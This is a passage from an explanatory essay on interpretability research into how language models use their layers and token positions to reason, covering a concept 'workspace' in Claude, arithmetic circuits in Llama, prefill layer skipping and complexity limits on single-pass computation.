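In one example, Claude had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook", the lens showed "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" in the middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

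Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers a workspace, after global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it.

The boundaries are approximate. Some models change more gradually, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. The early layers may also contain concepts that the lens doesn't detect. The experiment with blended countries still suggests that something changes near layer 38, because the model's states began to settle on one country there even when the researchers measured them without the lens.

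### How much the workspace holds

To estimate how many words are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state h as a sum of a few lens directions v plus a remainder r:

h = a_1 v_1 + … + a_k v_k + r, with every a_i ≥ 0

They increased k, the number of words, until adding another word improved the fit less than adding a random direction would. The median k was about 25 in the workspace layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. Even in the workspace layers, these words explained at most 10% of the variance in the model's state beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the rest concerns syntax and bookkeeping.

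Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were prominent at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 became prominent after the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. Claude was apparently representing the category, which the lens translated into many animal names. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the workspace's contents form a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of independent items. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and Anthropic invited their review.

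### Changing an intermediate step

Two-hop questions are a good test of whether the model reasons with these concepts. Yang et al. (2024) and Biran et al. (2024) studied them in open models such as LLaMA-2. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that, in work from that period, LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to apply it in the second hop.

Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that Claude nearly always completes correctly, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". They then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, much as Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

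Across 50 two-hop prompts, the swap made the new correct answer the model's top prediction in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "eight". If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "eight", both swaps should work at the same depth.

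The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the representation. They averaged the model's states over prompts that imply the same intermediate in different ways, then split each average into a part along lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the lens part at its original values, that fell to 6%. The remainder therefore had most of its effect by altering the lens part in later layers.

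In longer calculations, several intermediate results appear in sequence. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to find 21, then 42, then 49. The lens showed none of these numbers in the first third of the network. In the workspace, they rose together in the lens's ranking at first, but 21 reached the top around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each number affected the calculation at about the depth where the lens found it.

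Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports that a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave weaker results. The main findings held, but the arithmetic sequence did not appear, perhaps because of an experimental error or because the model is less capable. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate.

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suspects that these questions were too easy. To find the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could work out separately that the answer is French and that it is a capital, then combine the two into "Paris" without first identifying France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the results in Claude, where, in the middle layers, the intermediate swap worked better than the answer swap.

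If the workspace is shared, several operations should be able to use the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of edit succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens.

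### The same information used in two ways

Claude may use a fact about a text without using the workspace's representation of it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages whose language was obvious but never named. Given a Spanish passage, Claude had to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. The researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

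After the swap, Claude said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for that language's word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. Across eight passages, the swap changed Claude's reports of the language and its inferences from it in nearly every trial, but had little effect on how it continued the passage or whether it noticed the inserted sentence. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so finding it did not show which tasks used it.

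The swap did not alter the model's states at the passage, so Claude could still use the Spanish words there when it continued the text. It could also use them when it named an author, but the edited concept determined that answer. Claude therefore uses its knowledge of the language in at least two ways. It can write Spanish because it has processed Spanish text, but it needs the concept "Spanish" to reach a different fact, such as an author's name.

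A concept can also serve different functions in the early and late layers of the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment with a passage that implies France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. The early representation therefore seems to help Claude follow an instruction about France, while the late one is closer to an intention to say the word.

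### Reading without the workspace

A swap tests only one concept at a time. To find out what depends on the workspace as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of middle layers. They were trying to disrupt the model's reasoning but not its ability to say the answer, so they left in the directions for its ten most likely next tokens.

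Even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers, Claude could still judge sentences, extract answers from a passage, classify the sentiment of a text, pick the odd one out and answer multiple-choice questions. But the ablation that nearly eliminated correct answers to two-hop questions also damaged summaries, analogies, translation, trivia questions, sonnets and a simple cipher. Claude did much worse on these tasks than Haiku 4.5 did with its workspace intact. Claude's performance on school math problems dropped less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately, presumably because the written text could hold the intermediate results.

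Most of Claude's predictions when continuing ordinary documents changed little after the ablation. Those that did change often depended on something Claude had to infer from the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist after whom a species was named. Without the strongest lens directions, Claude wrote equally fluent text that fit the general type of document but missed the specific inference.

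The form of the answer may partly explain this pattern. In all the tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from a few options or copy words from the text. In the tasks where performance fell most, it had to produce its own answer. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the workspace, yet performance on trivia questions fell sharply. Testing the same facts in both formats would be a fairer comparison.

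Even so, the results suggest that reading has two parts. Claude can parse sentences, judge their tone and find stated facts without the small set of representations that two-hop reasoning requires, which supports the view that much of interpretation is not problem solving. But without them, it has trouble working out what a text is about when the text does not say so. This part of interpretation depends on the same representations as reasoning, as one would expect if reading includes problem solving.

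The two could still work differently even though they share those representations. The model might recognise a topic at once but infer a spider step by step, then store both results in the same format.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found a more direct sign that a difficult interpretation can require extra processing. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". The researchers gave Qwen the text "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break, which could begin a story or a song. The lens showed these phrases and then "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the context clear, the phrases became much less common and the genre appeared earlier.

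They then pushed the model's states away from the directions for these phrases. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the edit it was more likely to praise the nutritional value of eggs. This result nearly passes the fourth test, that a model should do more work when a prompt is harder to interpret. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers chose prompts where the phrases were already prominent, and simply removing the phrases had little effect. The phrases also appeared on gibberish, so they may indicate confusion rather than an attempt to resolve it.

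### Objections to the workspace account

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that the model can still do without the workspace "automatic", but they have no independent way to predict which tasks these will be. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the workspace. The claim that automatic reading does not need the workspace would then be true by definition. Two-hop questions avoid this circularity because answering them requires an intermediate fact, however the model finds it. The problem remains for translation, whose decline under ablation shows that it depends on the workspace but not that it is a form of reasoning.

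Another difficulty is that the method covers only single tokens. In the invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a real workspace might contain a single concept for "sheepdog", or separate concepts for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The vocabulary instead has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". Removing lens directions may therefore leave part of the real workspace intact, and the model could be using that part for tasks it can still do.

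Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one system, because a model could, for example, use separate mechanisms for arithmetic and creative writing. The Jacobian lens selects directions that strongly affect later output, so it is not surprising that many parts of the network respond to them.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared machinery. In the middle layers, feedforward blocks amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads relay them especially faithfully between positions. The researchers added a concept to Claude's internal states and asked the model to name it. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence about attention heads inconclusive,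 because the measurements are averages and each head might carry only some of the concepts.

### Whether later layers combine results or refine them

If the workspace extends to layer 92, layers in the second half of the network should build on one another's results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign of this in open models. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and school math problems, they skipped one layer s and measured how much this changed what a later layer l adds to the residual stream:

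change = |Δ_l − Δ′_l| / |Δ_l|

Here Δ_l is the vector that layer l normally adds, and Δ′_l is what it adds after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less but still altered the next token's probabilities. When Csordás and colleagues skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions, later positions barely changed, except for a few layers at the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the current token and does not produce intermediate results for later use.

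They also tested whether harder questions use more depth. With e_l as the average effect of layer l on later layers at later positions, they computed the score

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score is higher when deeper layers matter more, but it did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a math problem, based on 20 examples at each level. In arithmetic problems, information from every token remained important until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation showed no delay. Between two Qwen models of different depths, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

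These findings suggest that ordinary language models do not meet the fourth test, since neither more hops nor harder mathematics led to deeper processing. Later studies partly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that harder problems do not activate deeper layers, and that models trained to write long chains of thought do not use more of their depth in each forward pass. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers work much like an ensemble, averaging many similar estimates to reduce error, rather than as successive stages that build on one another.

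Other results suggest that models use their depth less uniformly. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several model families and found that the middle and deep ones were essential for reasoning and generating text. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for predicting likely text, so a study's conclusion about depth depends on what it measures. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) that early layers mainly favour common words, and later layers revise these predictions using the context. When a model recalled a fact several tokens long, the first token needed more depth than the rest.

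Some of the disagreement may come from the word "refine". When a model answers immediately, its answer is the current prediction, so its late layers could calculate it without producing anything for later positions to use. Qu and Gomes's results fit this, since the answer in Llama-3.3 70B emerged gradually over the second half of the network.

This does not explain how Opus 4.5 can compute 42 and then 49 in the last third of its network if late layers hardly depend on one another. The models may differ, as Nanda's failure to find the sequence in Qwen suggests. The depth score may also miss rare chains of calculation, because it combines measurements from several positions in each answer, many of which may need no calculation.

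Training also seems to matter. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for deeper steps of a calculation, and Ye and colleagues' small models needed later layers to identify quantities further from the question. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on mathematics mostly did not produce this pattern. A transformer can therefore learn to use more of its depth for harder problems, but training on ordinary text does not reliably teach it to.

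## Which positions in the text do the work

A language model runs its layers at every position of a prompt, so it could solve a problem piece by piece along the way. Given "5 + 8 + 4 =", it could add 5 and 8 at the token "8" and add 4 to the result later. It could also add all three numbers at the last position. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested these possibilities in Llama-3-8B, which gets 99.4% of such sums right when it answers immediately.

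### A circuit that adds only at the end

Their method was to disable as much of the network as they could without spoiling the answers. In the first 15 of the 32 layers, they kept every token from picking up anything about the particular numbers elsewhere in the sum. To do this, they replaced each token's state after those layers with an average:

h̃_t = average of h_t over sums with the same token at position t and random numbers elsewhere

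Averaging removes any information about the 5 from the state at "8", but the state can still encode that the token is an 8 and that it is being added to an earlier number, because both facts hold for every sum in the average.

In the next two layers, the last token could attend to all earlier tokens, while each earlier token could attend only to itself. In the remaining 15 layers, every token, including the last, could attend only to itself. Throughout, every token could also attend to the marker that opens the text, because the model breaks down without it.

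This reduced circuit preserved 99.5% of the model's correct three-number sums. Accuracy collapsed when the first stage lasted one layer longer, and one layer of reading was not enough. Since the token "8" receives no information about the 5 in this circuit, the last position must do all the adding.

A sufficient circuit may still differ from what the intact model does. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore ran the full model and blocked only the last position's attention to earlier tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking the first of the two reading layers greatly lowered accuracy on all eight kinds of calculation tested, and blocking the second affected six of them. Removing 59 of the two layers' 64 attention heads from the full model left accuracy on three-number additions at 98.8%. Three of the remaining five heads each attended to a different number. The intact model may also compute partial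 sums, but its answers do not seem to depend on them.

The results are weaker for other calculations and models. The same circuit preserved only 71% of Llama-3-8B's correct two-number multiplications. In two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, the best circuits began reading after nine layers, read for seven or eight layers, and preserved between 44% and 79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation. The method requires each number to be a single token, so it can't be applied to Qwen and Gemma models.

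### Sums inside stories and programs

Mamidanna and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B the same two-number additions in other forms:

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Share of correct answers the circuit preserved |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| John has A cookies, Jane has B; how many together? | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| A short Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

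The first two prompts are also sentences, so ordinary words are not the obstacle. Those prompts name the operation and put the numbers right beside it. In the story, the model has to infer the operation from "together", and in the program it has to trace the names a and b back to their values. Reading a story or a program therefore seems to need some exchange between tokens that bare arithmetic does not.

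The failure does not show where this exchange takes place, because the circuit removes three things at once: the information about the numbers that tokens receive in the first 15 layers, all exchange among the earlier tokens after that, and the last position's access to those tokens after the two reading layers. Losing any one of these could be enough to cause the failure, and restoring them one at a time would show which ones matter.

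The missing computation may also be narrower than understanding the story. The averages came from prompts with the same wording and different numbers, so they could still encode that the problem calls for addition. Cheng and colleagues found that, in word problems too, Llama-3 8B moves the numbers to the last position at about the same two layers. The model may have to link each number to its owner, or to the word "cookies", before it can move the number to the last position.

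Caution is also needed because the outcome depends heavily on how researchers block early exchange between tokens. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives to their averages, such as letting each token attend only to itself and the opening marker. With all four, the circuit failed completely even on plain sums. Testing only those alternatives would have wrongly suggested that plain sums need early exchange between the numbers.

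### Adding months and weekdays

Llama-3.1-8B turns the question "What is six months after August?" into an addition problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours. Earlier research had found that models represent the months in a circle, so the model could in principle have moved six steps around it.

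Feucht and colleagues looked for a small set of directions, R, that carries one ingredient of the problem at the last position. They trained R so that copying only this part of the state from another question would change only that ingredient:

h′ = h + R Rᵀ (h_other − h)

The number of months to add reaches the last position at layer 15. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, the researchers could change either the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success. Just after that block, they could no longer change the inputs cleanly, but they could change the result. The pattern was almost the same for ordinary sums.

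They then exchanged states between the two kinds of problem. Copying the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the fourteenth month if you count past December. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. In the other direction, copying from the question about August into a sum made the model answer 14. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, this test still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

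In all these tasks, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward neurons, do the adding. They form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of different lengths. A group with a cycle of ten, for example, responds the same way to 4 and 14, so it tracks the last digit. This step doesn't use cycles of 7 or 12, the number of days in a week and months in a year.

Some of the solving happens before the last position. When Gemma-3-4B-it answered the question about Dallas, it used the copy of "Texas" at the "Dallas" token. A model may therefore fill in a fact about a word at that word's position, but combine two quantities only at the last position.

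### How much processing earlier tokens need

If the last position takes information from the earlier tokens in the middle layers, what happens at those tokens in higher layers should matter little. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, using four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they froze the states of all earlier tokens at some layer and used them unchanged in every higher layer. This stopped further processing at those tokens but kept their information available. In another experiment, they replaced the states with random vectors of the same length, which destroyed the information.

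Freezing the earlier tokens for the top half of the layers did not make the models worse at naming countries' capitals, and neither did inserting random vectors in roughly the top 30%. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but in the top third the models still answered "Rome", presumably because the last position already held the information it needed.

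Results on other tasks were more mixed. On questions about a passage, freezing did little harm from layer 20 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, but only from layer 30 in Mistral 7B. On summaries of news articles, random vectors clearly lowered the scores of two of the three models tested. On sums of single-digit numbers, freezing did little harm from about halfway up Llemma, a language model for mathematics, but random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. So the upper layers often still use information from the earlier tokens, even when those tokens need no further processing.

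When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed all attention from Llemma's upper layers, its accuracy on these sums fell to chance. This does not necessarily contradict Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit, in which the last position calculates without attending to the numbers again. Their circuit kept the last position's attention to itself and to the opening marker, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also removed.

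### Skipping layers during prefill

Engineers have used the same idea to make prefill cheaper. In *SwiftKV* (2024), Qiao, Yao and colleagues let prompt tokens skip every layer above some layer l. Later tokens still need keys and values to attend to in those layers, so the system computes them all from the state x that leaves layer l:

KV_j = W_j x_{l+1}, for every layer j > l

Here W_j is the matrix that layer j uses to produce keys and values. The last prompt token still passes through every layer, because the model uses that token's final state to produce the first token of the answer.

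Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.7% on seven benchmarks. Its average fell to 73.6% when prompt tokens skipped a quarter of the layers, 72.7% when they skipped half, and 66.1% when they skipped 62.5%. Qwen2.5 14B lost more, dropping 7.4 points when prompt tokens skipped half the layers. Qiao and colleagues had briefly retrained the attention matrices of the skipped layers to imitate the original model, so the upper layers may have learned to extract, at later positions, information they would otherwise have received already computed.

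He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, skipped layers without any retraining, which makes their results better evidence about how ordinary models work. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, the school math problems, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents:

| Layers that prompt tokens skip | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| Top third, except at the last prompt token | 80.2 | 63.1 |
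| Top third, at every prompt token | 77.3 | 11.5 |
| Top half, except at the last prompt token | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| Bottom third | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Whether the last token received full processing changed the HotpotQA score by more than 50 points. The effect was much smaller on GSM8K, presumably because the model writes out a solution there and processes each token it writes through all its layers. Skipping the top half of the layers also hurt performance on HotpotQA far more than on GSM8K. Combining facts from several documents seems to rely on middle-layer processing of the documents' tokens that a math problem a few sentences long doesn't need.

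The top layers may be dispensable for most of the prompt because they mainly turn a state into a prediction of the next token, and for every position except the last, the prompt already supplies that token. But the last position must still be able to attend to the earlier positions in those layers. When He and colleagues also left out the keys and values for the top third of the layers, both scores fell to about 2% or less.

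Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, estimate what the skipped layers would have received instead of reusing an earlier state unchanged. For each layer ℓ above a chosen layer S, they fit a linear formula on sample texts:

x̂_ℓ = A_ℓ x_S + b_ℓ

In Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers, most prompt tokens could stop normal processing after 16 layers. Scores fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points on two tests with long texts, although the true loss could be a few points. If a linear formula can replace the upper 48 layers at most tokens, those layers can compute little there that is both complicated and necessary for the answer.

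But Johnston and Smith gave the last few thousand tokens full processing, and these normally include the question, so their results are better evidence about how models read documents than about how they interpret requests. They also found that average error doesn't show which tokens the model gets wrong. In early tests, the model would retrieve a long number from the text correctly except for its last digit. Fully processing the tokens that received the most attention from the question restored retrieval in two of three smaller models. Scores fell by 16 and 14 points when the tokens were selected without using the question, so which tokens need more depth depends partly on what the user asks.

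Other systems make different compromises. *TokenGate* (2026) removes some prompt tokens from the upper layers, so later tokens cannot attend to them there. *OverFill* (2025) reverses He and colleagues' method by using the full model to read the prompt and a smaller version of the model to write the answer. *PDTrim* (2025) argues that prefill is the more sensitive phase because an error there affects the states of all the prompt tokens at once. He and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument if the errors arise in the lower layers, since skipping those layers destroyed performance.

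### States prepared for later use

A later position may use an earlier token's state even if the model computed that state for another purpose. For example, a model may compute "Texas" at the token "Dallas" to predict the next word, since "Dallas, Texas" is a common phrase. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such by-products breadcrumbs. They call the alternative pre-caching, where the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help at the current position.

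Training could produce either. It minimises the sum of the prediction errors at every position. A change in how the model processes position i affects the error at i and, through attention, the errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", which means that they kept the effect on later errors from influencing the weights. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but training never adjusts its weights to prepare those states for later use. The gap between its error and that of a normally trained model measures how much preparation helps.

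They first built a task in which preparation should pay off. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers x and has to output

y_n = sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}), with probability p

y_n = x_n, otherwise

Computing ten sines at once is hard for so small a network, so it helps to compute each one at its own position, even though it doesn't help with the prediction there. The normally trained model did this. With p = 0.3, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

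On ordinary text, the gap between normal and myopic training was much smaller. A GPT-2-style network with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not see earlier tokens reached 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs. In the Pythia models, the gap grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Today's leading models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to how much they prepare for later tokens.

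Preparation also mattered for multiplication. A GPT-2 network trained normally to multiply four-digit by eight-digit numbers got 99% of the products right, while a myopic one got 26%. Transformers can therefore learn to do useful arithmetic before the position where the result is used, although Llama-3-8B seems not to rely on this for short sums. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that training on the next token at every position leaves a model little capacity for intermediate results. Wu and colleagues' measurements on a Pythia model give this some support, because the training signal from the immediate prediction was consistently stronger than the signal from later ones.

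How far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in models trained on artificial grammars, the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, that computation also held considerable information about later steps.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked which kinds of information depend on preparation. In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from models trained with and without this restriction. Simple syntax, at least, appears to be a by-product of predicting the next word. Rofin and colleagues also point out a third way a state can come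 to hold information it does not need. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions will also appear at others.

For Gemma 2 2B, which they could not retrain, they removed one internal feature at a time at position i and measured the change d_j in the model's prediction of each later token j:

Q = (d_{i+2} + d_{i+3} + …) / d_{i+1}

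A high Q means that the feature mainly affects predictions further ahead. Surprisingly, the features most useful for guessing upcoming words from a single state tended to have a low Q. So reading a later word from an earlier state is poor evidence that the model prepared that word in advance. Features with a very high or very low Q were more likely to concern code or formal structure, and strengthening the high-Q ones made the model write more code. A Python program was also among the prompts on which Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit failed, but no experiment has yet connected the two findings.

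## How much can be solved before anything is written

A model that answers immediately must compute the first token of its answer from the prompt in a single pass through its layers. A 32-layer model uses the same 32 layers whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, shows that such a system has limits that training cannot remove. Experiments show how much current models can solve within those limits, and that many solve more when extra tokens come between the question and the answer.

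### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial steps

In the early 2020s, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer's forward pass can do no more than a threshold circuit of fixed depth. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

gate(x_1, …, x_m) = 1 if w_1 x_1 + … + w_m x_m ≥ θ, otherwise 0

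A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth counts the steps that have to happen one after another.

Attention and the feedforward block consist of weighted sums, products and a few simple functions. Threshold gates can carry out each of these in a fixed number of steps, even when a sum runs over thousands of positions. If one layer takes at most c steps, then a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens corresponds to a circuit with

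depth ≤ c · L

size ≤ some fixed power of n

A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The proof assumes the model stores its numbers with limited precision, as real models do.

The problems that such circuits can solve form a class that complexity theorists call TC0. It includes sorting a list and multiplying or dividing long numbers, so the limit is on how many steps can each depend on the result of the one before, rather than on the amount of calculation.

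### Following five cups

Some texts require many such steps merely to follow what happens. Suppose that five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. Where is the ball? A reader can follow it with a finger:

1 → 2 → 5 → 5 → 4

A language model that tracked the ball this way would need roughly one layer per swap, because each position can draw only on what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. A faster method is to combine neighbouring swaps first:

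First two swaps: 1 → 5, 2 → 1, 5 → 2

Last two swaps: 1 → 3, 3 → 1, 4 → 5, 5 → 4

All four, starting from place 1: 1 → 5 → 4

This takes two rounds instead of four, since the model can combine the last two swaps before it has located the ball, but it has to work out where a ball would go from every starting place. For n swaps, it needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. A model with a few dozen layers could therefore follow a long story if it had learned this method in training. But each doubling of the number of swaps adds a round while the number of layers stays fixed, so a long enough story would still need more rounds than the layers allow.

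With two cups, a shortcut removes the need for rounds. The ball ends where it began if the number of swaps is even, and threshold gates can count all the swaps at once. More elaborate shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five. A theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that tracking five objects through a series of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could follow five cups through stories of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

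Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no one has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. But this result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC0 and NC1, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

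The story of the cups makes it hard to define reading as what a model can do at once and solving as what takes many steps. By Hayes and Simon's standard, a reader understands the story once they can represent the cups and the effect of a swap, and finding the ball is a separate problem. But we would ordinarily say that someone who can't tell where the ball is hasn't followed the story. In that sense, comprehension alone can require a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. People can manage this because a longer story takes longer to read, which gives them time to update the ball's position at every sentence.

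But few prompts resemble this one. The theorem also concerns stories of unlimited length, so it doesn't prove that a particular model will fail on a story with twenty swaps, or even a thousand.

### What extra positions can and cannot add

Written reasoning avoids the limit because a model that writes "the ball is now in place 5" feeds that conclusion back in at the bottom layer and can start the next step from there. With T written tokens, the longest possible chain of computation grows from L layers to about (T + 1) · L. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites proofs from 2024 that written reasoning expands what transformers can compute, particularly on serial problems.

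Filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers "1 2 3" placed between the question and the answer, do not have this effect. They are identical for every problem, so feeding them back in gives the model no new information. Each one adds a column to the grid, with its own vector and run through all the layers. This makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so filler cannot take a model through more rounds of swaps than its layers allow. It may still help when a problem has several independent parts that would otherwise compete for room at the last prompt position.

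Early attempts to improve models' answers with filler text mostly failed. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in commercial models and found no benefit. A year later, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots on problems with independent parts, but only after special training. More recent models often benefit from filler without such training.

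### How long a task fits into an immediate answer

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other fields. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

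For each question, Ward and colleagues estimated how long a person would take with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of the times came from people who had solved the questions. For the rest, they relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, which had seen examples with human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate on questions of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a))

The time horizon is e^(a/b), the t at which p is one half. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, it was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. The estimate changed little when restricted to questions with measured human times or when any one model was left out.

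Ward and colleagues also used a measure that did not depend on human times. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used to reach a correct answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. That doesn't conflict with the limit on serial steps, because a written solution may include checks and restatements, and the remaining steps may not all depend on one another.

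Recall may inflate these figures. Some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, and a question that takes a person several minutes may take a model one step if it has memorized the answer. Ward and colleagues think the horizon still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly, because many of the other questions require a lot of reasoning. Forcing a short answer may also make the figures too low, because that format is unfamiliar to a model trained to reason in writing. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which models could write out their reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

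A time horizon in minutes covers the whole task, from the wording to the answer, so it doesn't show how much of the work is interpretation. We can learn more about that from individual problems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, collected 907 mostly easy competition problems and had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a strong high-school competitor would need for each. When the problem statement was repeated five times, Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right answer to about half of the problems it had estimated would take the competitor three to four minutes.

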